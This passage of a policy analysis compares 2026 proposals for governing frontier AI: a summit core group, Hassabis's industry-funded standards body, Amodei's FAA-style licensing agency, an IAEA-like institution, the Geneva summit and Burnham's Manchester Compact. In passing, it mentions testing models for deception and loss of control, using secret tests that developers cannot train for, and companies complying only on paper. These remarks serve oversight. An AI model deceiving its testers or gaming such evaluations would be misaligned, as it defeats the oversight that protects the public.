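- Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments.

The meetings between summits would affect companies most. A permanent team with a list of commitments and a meeting six months away would have had to ask the eight companies that missed the Seoul deadline to explain why. This would cost little and make broken promises more embarrassing, although embarrassment would remain the only penalty.

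The core group would take power from the hosts, who currently choose the guests and subjects, and from the countries left outside the group. None of the sixteen suggested members is in Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended Bletchley. If the summit rotated to Africa, no country there could bid. Switzerland is not on the list either, so it could not have bid for 2027, even though Velasco and colleagues argue that neutral venues help keep the major AI powers involved. Their proposal includes a periodic review of the membership criteria, which might fix this.

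A government that cannot shape a summit may not want to hold one. Velasco and colleagues accept that giving hosts freedom helped the series win high-level support, so they leave each host the final say over what its summit produces. This keeps hosting attractive but also lets a host drop a promise that the core group has spent two years preparing.

The G20 already has a troika, and what happened to it in 2026 is discouraging. South Africa should have been one of the three members because it held the presidency in 2025, but the United States shut it out.

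Of the four proposals, only this one would have China help run things from the start. Velasco and colleagues warn that China might not trust a permanent secretariat at the OECD, because it is not a member, and that relying heavily on the network of AI institutes could also exclude it.

### An examiner that the industry pays for

On 14 July 2026, two weeks after the US government lifted its order against Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe as an industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

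The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Developers would voluntarily share such models for review "up to 30 days before release". The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would look for signs of deception. It would consult the laboratories on the tests at first, and later write its own secret tests so that developers could not train for them. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

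TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day. The large laboratories would get a published procedure instead of a sudden order on a Friday evening, and perhaps a lawful way to slow down together. Countries that only buy frontier AI would get much less. TechCentral pointed out that African governments would have no voice in a body that decided which models reached their markets.

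Since the industry would provide most of the money, developers would be paying their own examiner. Hassabis would put independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, but he does not say who would choose them. A shared fund is still better than the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor and can presumably replace it. No single laboratory could dismiss an examiner that they all pay for. But a few laboratories acting together could cut its budget, so a law should set their contributions.

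The voluntary stage is a bigger weakness. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, who has noted that international financial standards worked because breaking them carried real penalties. With voluntary compliance, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". FINRA's history supports his point, since American brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. The phrase "up to 30 days" also sets no minimum, so a developer could hand over a model the day before release.

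Hassabis reasonably answers that nobody should make a test compulsory until it works. But he doesn't say when testing would become compulsory or who would decide that the test was good enough. A law could specify both. Without one, a company that did badly in the voluntary stage would have a strong incentive to argue that the tests were not ready.

It is also unclear which part of the government would supervise the body. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that it would be the Securities and Exchange Commission, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulating organisations. The commission would have to hire people who understand AI models.

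Once testing was compulsory, access to the American market would give the body some leverage over Chinese developers who want customers there. It would have less leverage over those who give their models away. For example, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, and he released his latest model openly, so no examiner can recall it.

### A federal agency with power to block

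A month before Hassabis's plan, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a stronger body modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Testing would be compulsory from the start for models above a computing threshold. It would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those four risks. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing.

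The aviation comparison supports testing a dangerous product before the public uses it, but it also shows what can go wrong when a regulator delegates. The FAA let Boeing employees approve parts of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Private AI testers might go easy on their clients to win more work. The agency could reduce this temptation by assigning testers to companies instead of letting companies choose them.

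thezvi has a related worry about the risk reports in Amodei's November plan, which is that a company could satisfy the letter of such a rule without taking it seriously. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its real policy. An agency that ran its own tests would depend less on such documents.

The obvious danger is that a president could use the agency to punish a company he disliked. The order of June 2026 showed how quickly an administration can act against a company. Amodei wants safeguards against favouritism but doesn't specify them. His best reply is that the government already has this power through export controls and has used it without published standards. A statute could require officials to give their reasons and let a court review them. That would protect companies only if Congress also restricted the government's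 export-control powers. Otherwise, as TechCentral noted of the Hassabis plan, a determined administration could act outside the new procedure.

Congress is unlikely to create such an agency soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, which he thinks is probably achievable. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, eleven Republican senators and up to forty Republican representatives would have to join them.

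Wiblin sees signs that narrower measures, including whistleblower protection and a duty to report incidents to Congress, might attract majorities that large. A reporting duty would also make the incident channel with China more useful.

Amodei would deal with China mostly through a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines, coordinate their safety rules, and deny the hardware to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally all of them eventually would. One standard is rejecting AI-powered repression, and the Chinese government is unlikely to accept this standard in the form Amodei intends. His plan could therefore slow Chinese developers, but it would not let anyone test their models.

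### What the nuclear comparison supports

The Call for Control asks governments to explore an international institution, and supporters of the idea often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's members pay according to their means and elect most of its board. Under the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, countries without such weapons accept the agency's inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. So governments will let foreign inspectors into very sensitive sites if they get something valuable for it. An AI institution could similarly offer access to frontier models or computing power to countries that accept inspection.

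The comparison is much less helpful on the main problem, the United States and China. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including both, and does not oblige any of the five to accept inspections. An AI institution on the same pattern would inspect everyone except the two countries where almost all frontier development happens. The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent, because the two rivals agreed to inspect each other.

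Nuclear material is also easier to count. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and an inspector can weigh it. A model's weights are a file that someone can copy, and nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, since training a leading model takes vast numbers of them and a lot of electricity. But an inspector can't tell what the chips in a data centre are computing by counting them, and developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability as methods improve.

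Even with plutonium and uranium, inspectors missed a lot. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was inspecting its declared sites. The nuclear system was also slow to build. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and the treaty did not take effect until 1970.

Better technology might solve part of this. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up work on verification tools that would let governments or companies that distrust each other make agreements. That is good advice whether or not anyone creates an institution, and it implies that the present tools are inadequate. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on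 military AI that Bessent reported from the Shenzhen meeting.

Some Americans object to any international body on principle. Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion column, argues that foreign governments are not bound by the US Constitution and could import restrictions on what AI systems may say. An institution that tested only for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks would have no reason to regulate speech, and its founders could write that limit into its charter. The Trump administration would probably still reject such an institution. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

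Other countries could start without the United States if they had something to bargain with. Their best asset is probably their customers. If the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada all required the same test before a company could sell a model to them, an American or Chinese developer would have a commercial reason to take it. But a developer might instead sell to them later or not at all, as the Europeans discovered when they sought access to Mythos. The group would need to be large enough that staying out of its markets cost a developer more than the test.

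### What Switzerland has announced

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister, announced the dates of the next AI summit while opening the 2026 AI for Good summit, an annual event that the UN's telecommunications agency runs in Geneva. According to NDTV, the AI summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with that year's AI for Good. The Swiss priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported that the government followed with a broad outline in August.

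Some of this matches what Velasco and colleagues recommended. Holding the two events together follows their suggestion that organisers coordinate their meetings with the UN's. It should also save small organisations money, since they can attend both on one air fare. Rösti wants to establish "stable and effective processes for international dialogue", but he did not announce a permanent team or a core group. The priorities also cover AI in general, so discussion of frontier models will have to share time with other topics.

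A rule against sponsor influence would be a useful safeguard in Geneva, because a company that helps pay for a summit may expect a place on the main stage or a say in the programme. Outsiders could check whether the rule was followed only if the organisers published who the sponsors were, what each had paid and which of them were speaking. Even a strict rule would leave most corporate influence untouched. OpenAI and Anthropic would get a hearing without sponsoring anything, because of the models they build.

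The Swiss organisers could improve the incentives most by holding a session on past commitments. The companies that signed the New Delhi commitments should publish their usage data by the time they reach Geneva. The organisers could invite each company to present its data, and list in the programme those that had none. They could do this without a new institution or anyone's consent.

### Burnham's proposed compact

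Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit and will hold its own leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI there. He set out four guardrails for it on 30 November 2026, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists:

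- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Most of this is already in the Paris Call, which Britain has signed. The compact would mainly add signatories, because the G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which was on the Paris lists.

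| Plan | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Geneva summit | Switzerland has announced the dates, venue and priorities |
| Carolina Principles | G20 ministers have agreed them, and leaders are due to adopt them in Miami |
| New technical standards from Britain's AI Security Institute | The institute is due to publish details for discussion before Miami |
| Manchester Compact | Burnham has proposed it, but its form and signatories are unsettled |

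The only agreed text in the table is the American one, in which governments accept that they should avoid creating new regulators. Burnham will inherit both the text and the presidency.

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. In a September speech, he recalled that the G20 had formed small working groups to agree on principles, which each country then put into effect, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). This worked partly because the countries involved already had supervisors who could enforce rules on banks, and because the American government wanted the others' cooperation. Few countries have a regulator with comparable power over frontier AI. Britain's AI institute still relies on companies to volunteer their models for testing, so a British law requiring tests would strengthen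 Burnham's case.

Narendra Modi asked the G20 for this before Burnham did. At its Johannesburg summit in November 2025, he called for a global compact on AI whose principles included human oversight, transparency and "safety-by-design", according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. The declaration from the AI summit he hosted three months later did not contain the word "safety". The incidents of 2026 have made the subject harder to avoid, but a leader's speech is still poor evidence of what the negotiators will agree to.

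Parekh relays a Politico report in which officials and others who know the British discussions said that few people know what form the compact will take. Britain will probably avoid any big move in Miami and begin with private talks. One senior figure described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", while another said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. A coalition of the willing can leave out Washington and Beijing, but a G20 agreement needs both, so the two goals conflict. If neither will accept independent checks, Burnham will have to choose between a weak compact that everyone signs and a stricter one outside the G20.

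The institute's standards are the most practical part of the plan, because other governments could use them without signing anything. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help hosts such as Switzerland that are not in the network of AI institutes. But The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute wrote to him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Its standards can therefore specify which tests developers should run and what they should disclose, but passing those tests can't yet prove that a model is safe. Hassabis's proposed body and Amodei's proposed agency would face the same limit.
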